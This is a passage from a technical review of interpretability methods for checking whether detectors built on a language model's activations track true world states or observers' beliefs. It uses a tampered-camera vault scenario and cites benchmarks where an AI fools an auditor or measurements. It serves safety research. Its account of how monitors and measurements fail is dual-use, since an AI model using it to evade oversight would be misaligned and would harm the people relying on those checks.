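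The graphs revealed more about what the toxicity probe detects. The researchers trained it on toxic sentences paired with polite versions that kept the same meaning, and they expected this to prevent it from relying on topical keywords. Yet two first-layer features accounted for most of the predictable variation in its score. One responds to insults about intelligence, and the other to expletives and slurs. The researchers found these features by predicting the score from which features were present, so this evidence is correlational. It still suggests that the probe mostly detects abusive words, so a developer who wants to detect harmful intent would have a reason to look for another detector.

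The truthfulness features were harder to interpret. One of the most informative responds to place names, but the researchers call it a falsehood detector because the data include statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". They describe another as both a detector of newswire-style factual claims and a feature for city names. Labels this uncertain can't support a distinction as fine as the one between truth and accepted opinion.

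### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* also reports that the shape of a probe's attribution graph predicts the probe's accuracy. The researchers calculated 35 properties of each graph, such as the number of nodes and how concentrated the influence was, and averaged them over 100 prompts for every combination of concept and layer. A model trained on these averages predicted the accuracy of held-out combinations in Gemma with a rank correlation of 0.91. Graphs for more accurate probes generally had fewer dominant nodes and stronger edges.

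Some of this correlation may come from interpolating between neighboring layers. The test held out individual combinations of concept and layer, so the training data could include the same concept at the layers on either side. Graphs at neighboring layers shared about 90 percent of their features from the early middle of the model onward, and their probes probably had similar accuracies.

The team also measured accuracy on a different direction from the plain difference between class averages that it traced in the graph. The accuracy is for a version corrected for correlations among activations. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, these two kinds of probe were almost perpendicular.

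In Llama, the overall correlation was 0.81, but it fell to 0.34 (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.74) after the researchers subtracted each concept's average accuracy. This is weak evidence that graphs can be used to identify the best layer for a given concept. The corresponding correlation in Gemma was about 0.91, so the result may depend on the model. Llama has fewer layers, and its accuracy on two of the concepts hardly varied from layer to layer.

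Even a perfect version of this predictor would not help us choose between equally accurate detectors, because it predicts accuracy on data like the training data, where both score the same. A human simulator may have the simpler and more concentrated graph, since what the camera shows can be easier to compute than what happened. To help, a predictor would have to be trained on pairs of detectors that agree on ordinary data and have known errors elsewhere, and then work on new kinds of error.

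### Comparing the graphs of two detectors

If two linear probes read the same layer at the same token, their full graphs differ only in the edges into the final node. The features, their activations and the edges between them are the same because the model upstream of both probes is the same.

Pruning each graph separately can make the detectors look more different than they are. Suppose pruning removes nodes with an influence below 0.10, and a feature has an influence of 0.11 on detector A and 0.09 on detector B. The feature appears in A's graph but not in B's, although the detectors use it almost equally.

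A better approach is to rescale the probes, subtract one from the other as before, and build a single graph for the difference. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that already lets users trace the difference between the scores of two output words. Replacing the words with probes would be a modest extension. The graph shows what feeds the features that separate the probes, and pruning keeps the nodes that matter to the choice between them.

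The sign of each path also matters, because the usual influence measure discards it. Take the earlier probe that cancels out belief, with weights 1 and −1 on the activations *W* + *B* and *B*. In an ordinary scene with *W* = *B* = 1, treat the two activations as features with values 2 and 1:

- The edges into the probe are 2 and −1. After taking absolute values and scaling, the shares are ⅔ and ⅓.
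- *W* and *B* each supply half of the first feature's input, and *B* supplies all of the second's.
- The influence of *W* is ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. The influence of *B* is ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 = ⅔.

Belief appears twice as influential as the world state in a probe that ignores belief completely. Adding the signed effects gives the correct totals of 1 for *W* and 1 − 1 = 0 for *B*. An investigator should therefore use influence to decide which nodes to examine and signed effects to decide what the detector depends on. The signed sum is reliable only while the same features stay active, which the investigator can check by patching.

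Attribution graphs also include only active features by default, which causes a problem for the vault. In an untampered scene, a feature for tampering would usually be inactive, so neither detector's graph would show the connections that should distinguish belief from world state. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, and they recommend comparing pairs of prompts to find candidates. For the vault, the investigator could find a tampering feature in other text, add it to the graph and examine its weights. Its edges would be zero, because each edge is a weight multiplied by the source's activation.

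Each graph covers only one prompt, so the comparison also needs many prompts. In the Concept-Targeted Attribution experiments, most of each graph varied between prompts, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A difference between two detectors deserves more weight if it recurs across prompts, and if it also appears with a transcoder from another training run.

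The investigator can compare probes at different layers by the total signed effect of the same upstream feature on each probe's score. A cross-layer transcoder helps because one feature can contribute at several later layers, so the investigator doesn't have to match features across separate dictionaries.

### Why attention looked where it did

Freezing attention makes the edges linear but removes an important part of the explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the direct effects in its own graphs are exact but leave out how features change the attention patterns. A graph can therefore show that a head copied information from one token to another without showing why the head attended to the first token.

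Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph traces the next word, "Sally", to the earlier appearance of "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. This omission doesn't lower the completeness and replacement scores, because both are calculated with the attention pattern frozen, so a graph could score 1.0 on both and still leave out the main step.

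This limitation is serious for separating belief from fact. In the lookback mechanism, a head finds "coffee" because the marks for Carla and the cup match copies stored beside that word. A frozen graph would show information moving from "coffee" to the answer but not the match that selected it, so it would omit how the answer depends on Carla. If the belief-selecting and fact-selecting directions that Steele and colleagues found also work by steering attention, the graph would omit their effect too. Two detectors could then seem to have the same source, even if attention selected the stored word based on what Carla believes for one and what is true for the other.

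Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before a head divides its attention, it gives each earlier token a score that depends on the activations at both tokens. If the activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = sum over all *i* and *j* of *f*ᵢ *g*ⱼ (*d*ᵢ · *M* *d*ⱼ)

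Here *f*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the token the head attends from, *g*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ are the activation and direction of a feature at the token it attends to, and *M* is a matrix belonging to the head. The formula leaves out the reconstruction errors and constant terms, which also contribute. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge, so they could tell which heads needed explaining.

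In one example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The "Yes" came through a feature for plausible properties, and the "No" through a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from features at the word "banana", including fairly generic ones for nouns. The inputs differed slightly, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

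The attention heads carrying the information did explain them. One group attended to "banana" when the color matched, and another when it didn't. Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one only in the input that determines where these heads attend, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

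A similar mechanism might explain the place-name features behind Gemma's truthfulness probe. If attention heads compare "France" with "Berlin" and then copy something from one of those words, a frozen graph would show place names feeding the probe but omit the comparison, so a truth detector could look like a geography detector. It's also possible that the probe really does depend on the topic of the statements. Only a trace through attention, or a test on other topics, could distinguish between these explanations.

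Tracing the comparison would still not prove that a detector's score depends on whether a statement is true. Attention heads that match "yellow" with "banana" may be responding to what people usually say about bananas. The same heads might well respond the same way to a widely accepted mistake.

Kamath and colleagues placed sparse autoencoder features at every layer because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. This keeps each route short, but it makes attributions through the MLPs nonlinear, and they may hold only close to the original prompt. The method also explains each token's score separately, although tokens compete for a head's attention. A head may attend to "banana" because "banana" scored high or because every other token scored low, and finding out which still takes manual work.

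Other work looks for the signals that direct attention but doesn't build a full graph. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that the model writes into tokens and that determine where heads attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds such signals in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, including ones that bind related items, and calculates how much each contributes to a head's attention scores. Binding signals are especially relevant to belief because lookbacks depend on them.

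Another option is to replace attention layers with components that are easier to interpret, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a tool that combines Lorsa with transcoders on Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention unit in a graph, the tool lists the pairs of features that caused the unit to attend from one token to another. This is close to what tracing a belief detector requires, but as with transcoders, the replacement layers may not work the way the originals do.

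Researchers can also change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further so that each token attends to fewer others. The sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one to account for 90 percent of the attribution between features. But its graphs describe the retrained model, where a detector fitted to the original could have different sources. For the trace to apply, a developer would have to deploy the sparse model and fit the detectors to it.

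## When the signal arrives through many small connections

An attribution graph is unreadable until someone prunes it to its largest connections. Pruning is safe only if the connections removed have little combined effect. A diffuse signal reaches the detector through many small connections, so it can supply most of the detector's score and still be missing from the pruned graph.

### One visible route and 550 hidden ones

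Suppose a vault detector gets its score through 551 routes. One carries the world state *W* and contributes 0.45 when the diamond is there. The other 550 carry the viewer's belief *B* and contribute 0.001 each:

score = 0.45*W* + 550 × 0.001*B* = 0.45*W* + 0.55*B*

The threshold is 0.5.

| Scene | From *W* | From *B* | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, no tampering | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | present (right) |
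| Diamond gone, no tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 | absent (right) |
| Diamond gone, camera tampered with | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | present (**wrong**) |

If an investigator prunes every connection smaller than 0.005, only the route from the world state remains, and the detector looks like a direct translator. Patching that route seems to confirm this, because the score drops by 0.45, 450 times the effect of any other route.

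Testing the small routes one by one takes too much data. Suppose each route's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over *n* prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.05/√*n*. For an effect of 0.001 to be two standard errors from zero, *n* has to be 10,000, so testing all 550 routes takes 5.5 million patches.

The effect is much easier to measure when the whole group is patched at once. The total effect is 0.55, and if the routes vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 0.05 × √550, or about 1.17. About 18 prompts then give the same precision. But the investigator has to know which routes belong to the group, and a real model has millions of candidates.

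Small effects usually cancel, but fitting the detector can give them the same sign, so that they add up. If the 550 routes had random signs, their total would typically be around 0.001 × √550, or 0.02, which is harmless. On ambiguous data, however, any direction that correlates with belief also correlates with the label, so using each one improves the fit slightly. A penalty on large weights favors using them all. If a model has 100 copies of a signal, spreading a weight of 1 evenly over them reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 0.01.

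### Interference weights

A model also has many interference weights, which are connections that are irrelevant or harmful to its behavior. They exist because the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, if three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5. A component that reads the first feature also picks up −0.5 times the activation of each of the others. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.016, but there are far more pairs of features than in this example.

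In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied networks for which they knew the ideal connections. One network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them, so each feature should connect only to itself. When they trained this network twice from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated ideal connections, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

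Olah and colleagues describe this work as very preliminary. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying alignment, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny. The claim is even less certain for detectors. Training discourages interference that hurts the model's own predictions, but developers usually fit a probe after that training ends. A connection that makes no difference to the model's output can still affect the probe's score.

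Interference can also have a consistent sign. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features are correlated, small networks can arrange them so that interference reinforces the signal instead of adding noise. People's beliefs are usually true, so a language model might store truth and belief in overlapping directions. Interference from belief would then push a truth detector's score the right way in ordinary scenes and the wrong way in a theft, where belief and truth differ. This extrapolates from small networks, but it would produce a detector like the one in the example above.

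### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with transcoder features and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and output tokens. This gave about 331 million connections, because each pair had its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream.

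In one example, the model is completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" and has reached "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each connection. *Effectiveness* is how much the connection changes the model's output probabilities. *Helpfulness* is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when they remove the connection, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. For a connection to a single output token,

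effectiveness = ½ × *w*² × average of *s*²*p*(1 − *p*)

where *w* is the size of the connection, *s* is the source's activation and *p* is the probability of the output token. Suppose *s* = 1. A connection of size 3 to a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00005. A connection of size 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.026, more than 500 times as much.

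This is why a connection's size does not show whether it is useful or harmful. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is large, but other routes make "utions" so improbable that the connection hardly affects the output. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", and the little effect it has is harmful.

Looking at the largest connections sometimes helps, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest connections went to pieces of Chinese characters. But for a feature that detects line breaks in code, the largest positive inputs came from the token's position in the text. Position also affected the feature through attention, but in nearly the opposite way, so the two effects mostly canceled.

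When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70 percent of connections, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss), from a starting point of 3.38. Removing 85 percent raised it by about 0.07 nats. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

In a random sample of 7,765 connections, about 2.4 percent accounted for an estimated 90 percent of the total helpful effect, and about 13.6 percent accounted for 99 percent. Scaled to the whole model, those shares are roughly 8 million and 45 million connections. These totals add up the effects of removing connections one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. The small share of connections that carries most of the helpful effect still contains more numbers than the original model. A choice between detectors that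 depended on the last 10 percent of the signal could involve tens of millions of connections.

Each estimate of helpfulness used a billion tokens of text, because a single connection usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The constructed example uses only 10,000 prompts.

The percentages probably don't hold for larger models. This model has no normalization and no routes through several layers, and its tokens and outputs need no interpretation. Turner and colleagues also left the transcoder's reconstruction error out of their scores, and they don't expect the two measures to scale well to frontier models, except perhaps for connections to output tokens. Larger models probably do have interference, though. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had already found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

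Effectiveness is easy to adapt to a detector by measuring changes in the detector's score instead of the model's output, but helpfulness is harder to adapt because it depends on labels. On the ambiguous data, removing any one of the 550 belief routes lowers the score for a real diamond from 1.000 to 0.999, slightly further from the correct value of 1. All 550 routes therefore count as helpful, so keeping only the helpful connections would remove none of them.

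### Signals that the features miss

A dictionary's reconstruction error can also contain a diffuse signal, and this error appears in a graph only as error nodes. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured public dictionaries for two small Pythia models and found that those that keep a fixed number of features left 6 to 17 percent of activation variance unexplained.

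Such figures can make a dictionary look much better than it is, as Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Many models have a few enormous activations that affect attention and hardly depend on the text. Most of the variance then lies along one direction, which a dictionary reproduces easily. If that direction holds a share *v* of the variance and the dictionary captures it almost perfectly, then

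unexplained share of everything else ≈ total unexplained share ÷ (1 − *v*)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, a dictionary explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained, so the error was about 890 times larger than the total figure suggested. Across the models tested, the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained left 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

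Among dictionaries released by other groups, the error outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the total error for Gemma Scope 2 and 1.02 to 1.05 times for several others, including Llama Scope. For Qwen Scope it is about 99 times, but excluding the most extreme 0.8 percent of activations lowers this to about 1.03 times. An investigator should therefore calculate this error before relying on a dictionary.

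Delisle and Tan also trained dictionaries on activations with the dominant direction removed, then added it back. This cut the remaining error by a third for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 percent for the other models tested.

A weak signal spread over many features is especially likely to end up in the error. The Pythia-70M dictionaries that Li tested keep the 16 strongest of 32,768 features at each token and set the rest to zero. If belief is spread over hundreds of weakly active features, most of them will be set to zero.

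Removing one feature can also push features near the cutoff across it. When Li removed one, the next layer's dictionary kept a different set of features in 74 to 89 percent of cases, and the features that entered or left the set accounted for most of the change. A standard attribution graph misses these features because it assumes that the set stays the same. Li's alternative recalculates which features make the cutoff, and on one pair of layers it reduced the median relative error in the predicted changes from 0.739 to 0.121. But on a grammar task, the method that predicted features more accurately was less accurate at predicting the model's output. Including the borderline features may therefore improve the description of the dictionary without improving the description of the model.

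The part of a model's activations that a dictionary misses can matter to a detector even if it has little effect on the model's output. The dictionary described in Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* explains 75 percent of the variance, and using its reconstruction in place of the real activations raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 3.05. But the part a dictionary missed supplied most of the score of Tiwari and colleagues' probe for hard-coded answers.

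Some of the error consists of ordinary features that didn't fit in the dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error into a part that a linear formula could predict from the activations and a part that it couldn't. New dictionaries trained on the second part produced less interpretable features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that dictionaries trained only on clinical text left less error on such text than dictionaries trained on broader text, and less of that error was linearly predictable. An investigator could similarly train a dictionary on text that resembles the detector's inputs. This should recover some missing features, but it probably won't remove the error that a linear formula can't predict.

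### Plotting the cumulative effect

An investigator can rank the routes and plot how much of the score they explain together, instead of pruning at a fixed size. For the constructed detector, the top route explains 45 percent, the top 101 explain 55 percent, and the top 451 explain 90 percent. A detector with three routes that contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 reaches 100 percent after three. The curve shows when a signal is spread across many routes, but not what the signal is about.

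In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of components for this purpose. At each training step, they pick a random number *k*, mostly preserve the *k* highest-ranked components, and move the others toward their values from a counterfactual prompt. They then adjust the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. Because *k* varies, the same ranking works for small and large groups of components. When they use dictionary features, they also rank the reconstruction error as its own item, so an important error shows up in the curve.

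It is better to look at the whole curve than to reduce it to one number. The MIB benchmark uses the area under the curve, which Arora and colleagues criticize for two reasons. First, a group of components can favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and this excess can offset failures at other group sizes. Their own method leads the benchmark with a score of 5.6, whereas groups that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1. Second, the area depends mostly on large groups, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from groups containing at least half of the components. They propose a second measure that counts correct answers and gives small groups more weight.

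A long, slowly rising curve can also be an artifact of the tool. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single-step routes that gives the same output. The many small connections apparent in a detector's inputs could therefore be one longer route in the real model.

### Patching the group at its source

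An investigator doesn't need to list the 550 belief routes if they all start from the same belief computation. If the investigator holds that computation at *B* = 1 and switches *W* off, all 550 routes stay active, so the score is 0.55 and the detector correctly fails the test.

As in the earlier vault test, an undiscovered copy of the belief would spoil the result. If the copy fed 250 of the routes, the score would fall to 0.30 and the detector would pass, even though it would score 0.55 in a real theft.

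An investigator who has no reference can at least measure the total effect of the small routes by patching them all together. Comparing a suspected belief group with random groups of the same size would show whether its effect is unusual. However, patching hundreds of routes at once makes unnatural combinations of activations more likely, and the remaining components may compensate for the change.

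### Turning the unexplained share into a bound

The investigator can also use the unexplained part of the score to set bounds on the verdict. Suppose all the contributions are positive. In a theft, the world-state part drops to zero and the belief part stays the same. The unexplained part could drop to zero or stay the same, so the score lies between the belief part alone and the sum of the belief and unexplained parts.

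| World state | Belief | Unexplained | Score in a theft | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 to 0.55 | undecided |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 to 0.55 | undecided |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.40 | catches the theft |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 | misses the theft |

The first row describes the constructed detector after pruning. The investigator has found only the good route, but the bound already shows that finding this route isn't enough reason to trust the detector.

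The bound can be hard to meet. If 38 percent of a detector's score were unexplained, as in Zhuo and colleagues' graphs for output words, the detector would pass only if the part traceable to belief were below 12 percent.

The investigator can calculate the unexplained share of the difference between two linear probes that read the same activations. Most of that difference could be traceable even if each probe has a large unexplained share.

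The bound fails if positive and negative contributions cancel inside the unexplained part. In the second row of the table, the unexplained 0.25 might be 0.65*B* − 0.40*W*. In a theft, the negative term disappears and the score rises to 0.30 + 0.65 = 0.95, well above the bound's maximum of 0.55. The bound also omits signals that are zero in every ordinary scene and active only during tampering. It is therefore better at showing that an investigation is incomplete than at proving a detector safe.

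### Models with few connections

Developers could avoid much of the problem by training models with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then removed as many nodes (individual neurons and channels) as they could while keeping good performance on simple tasks. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss.

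One circuit chooses the right quotation mark to close a string, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another averages a signal over the preceding text to track how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and they did, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the sparse model uses the mechanism they found.

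*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can explain many of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models. If a detector read from such a model, 550 small routes would be harder to overlook. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found that the sparse models still spread some concepts over several nodes. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

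Researchers have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest building a bridged model for a narrow subject, such as deception. That might suit a detector, but the results are preliminary.

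Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that pruning can produce circuits that the model doesn't use. In one test, Drori changed a pronoun task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it with over 95 percent accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

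Another of Drori's tests closely resembles the choice between detectors. The prompts mention two people, and the right pronoun refers to the first. In every pruning prompt, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. On new prompts where both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 performed well enough on the original prompts to keep. Many of those gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new prompts, because pruning on ambiguous data had discarded the model's correct mechanism and kept a wrong one.

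Part of the cause is the loss of small contributions. Pruning shrinks the activations, so normalization scales up whatever is left. If the original model had 100 nodes that each pushed slightly toward the right answer, a circuit with five of them could look complete after rescaling. When Drori held the normalization divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They also generalized better to the same-gender prompts for the bigger model, but worse for the smaller one.

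Drori criticizes the pruning method, not sparse training itself. An investigator could still use a sparse model, but should trace a detector in the full model instead of relying on a small circuit pruned from it.

### Decomposing the weights

Another approach keeps the ordinary model and splits its weights into simpler pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) does this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces and a small correction term add up to the original weights. Of 9,972 pieces in use, the model needs an average of about 205 at each token.

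Braun and colleagues use a stricter test of whether a piece is unnecessary than ordinary pruning does. Suppose two pieces contribute +0.3 and −0.3 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, so pruning could discard both, although the model depends on each. Braun and colleagues require the output to stay the same when they remove the unnecessary pieces in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. A comment on Drori's post recommends the same test for pruned circuits. The test would also help with a diffuse signal that contains opposite effects, because removing only the positive half would expose them.

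The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.94 to 3.02 when only the necessary pieces are active, depending on how the researchers decide which pieces are necessary. The original model reached those higher losses 8 to 12 percent of the way through its training. The pieces also withstand only a limited search for damaging combinations. The KL divergence between the resulting output and the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but a large part of the model's behavior is clearly missing.

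It is also unclear whether splitting the weights would remove interference. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as an open question. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the pieces, since they still communicate through the same crowded residual stream. Olah and colleagues doubt that separate mechanisms always add up neatly in the weights. In their example, a model has to double two features and stores them as opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 then doubles both, and no sum of two separate weights describes it naturally. If truth and belief shared a weight in this way, a decomposition could assign it to one piece, and an investigator would still have to find out which signal was reaching the detector through it.

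## Reaching a verdict and testing whether it predicts errors

Tracing gives the investigator three numbers for each detector: how much of its score comes from the world-state computation, from the belief computation, and from unidentified sources. The investigator should write down a rule for choosing a detector from these numbers before tracing anything. Each earlier step involves choices that can shift the numbers, such as which counterfactual prompts to use or whether to corrupt or restore, and someone who already prefers one detector could probably find a combination that favors it.

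### A rule that allows abstaining

The investigator scales both detectors so that an ordinary scene with a diamond scores 1 and an ordinary scene without a diamond scores 0. The world share is the drop in the score when they switch off the world state and hold belief fixed. The belief share is the drop when they switch off only belief. The unexplained share is 1 minus the other two shares.

By the bound given earlier, a detector's score in a theft lies between its belief share alone and its belief and unexplained shares together. Detector A is sure to score lower than detector B in a theft if the top of A's range is below the bottom of B's, which means that

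B's belief share − A's belief share > A's unexplained share

The investigator chooses A only if this condition holds, chooses B only if it holds with A and B swapped, and otherwise abstains. The better of two detectors may still be bad, so the investigator uses A only if the top of its range is also below the threshold of 0.5.

| Case | Detector | World share | Belief share | Unexplained | Score in a theft |
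|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 1 | B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| 2 | A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| 2 | B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.70 |

In case 1, the belief shares differ by 0.50, more than A's unexplained 0.20, so the investigator chooses A. A's score in a theft is at most 0.30, so A also meets the second condition.

In case 2, the investigator abstains because the belief shares differ by only 0.25 and A's unexplained share is 0.40. The world state supplies 75 percent of the traced part of A's score, compared with 43 percent for B, but that isn't enough to justify choosing A. If A's unexplained part follows belief and B's follows the world state, A scores 0.55 in a theft and B scores 0.40, so A would miss a theft that B catches.

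The rule also never selects max(*W*, *B*), the detector that single interventions could not distinguish from the direct translator, because its whole score counts as unexplained. The rule can still fail if large opposite contributions cancel inside the unexplained part, as described earlier. The shares are estimates from a sample of prompts, so the investigator should use the least favorable value within each margin of error.

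A verdict from this rule is a prediction about scenes nobody has labelled. Several groups have tested whether internal evidence can support such predictions.

### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested, like `(())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore get every training answer right by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. The 1,000 test strings, such as `))((`, had equal counts but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

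All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 of them followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 percent of the time. Another 18 answered according to whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They could not have used that shortcut on familiar strings, where it gives many wrong answers.

Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68 percent had such a head.

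They also tested predictions for models left out of the analysis. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen other model (0.5 is chance). A "setting" is a combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training).

| Information used for the prediction | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
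|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In familiar settings, knowing how the models were trained gave better predictions than looking inside them. In new settings, that knowledge was nearly useless, but the internal evidence still helped. The general statistics did slightly better than the interpretable head, but people can guess what the head implies without first collecting models whose behavior on new strings is known.

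### Whether the evidence has to be causal

Li and colleagues next forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removes any such pattern. Some heads had always attended more to the positions that broke the nesting rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less after the change. Other heads had switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended, and models with these heads followed the rule more. Both kinds of head predicted nesting, even though the second kind had made models follow the rule less.

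In a second experiment, 79 models turned English statements into questions, again with two rules that agreed on the training data. A similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model followed with an AUROC of 0.76, but removing the pattern made almost no difference. The reversal seen in the parentheses models did not recur here, so Li and colleagues call it "a proof of existence".

So a pattern can be a good sign of how a model will behave without causing the behavior, and an investigator who throws out all correlational evidence may lose useful information. But Li and colleagues could check their correlation against 180 models whose behavior on the test strings they knew, and someone choosing between two detectors usually has no such record. The investigator also wants to know what a particular score depends on, which an intervention measures directly. It therefore makes sense to keep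 causal shares in the decision rule and give weight to a correlational sign only after it has predicted the errors of other detectors.

The experiment also gives a reason for caution about causal evidence. Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had substantial effects on the test strings, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had backups that worked on familiar strings and became unreliable on new ones. As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, a component that seems unnecessary in ordinary scenes may still matter in a scene showing a theft.

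### Redwood's tampering benchmarks

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, is a closer match to the vault. It introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all look good although the outcome is bad. In one, each example is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the highest shine of any item in the list, the highest hardness, and whether the list's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has overwritten the code for the shine and description measurements.

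The other datasets consist of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may try to fool the auditor, an artificial task about text edits, and programs that pass their tests but may be wrong. Developers get a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set without true labels. They must then rank real successes above fake ones.

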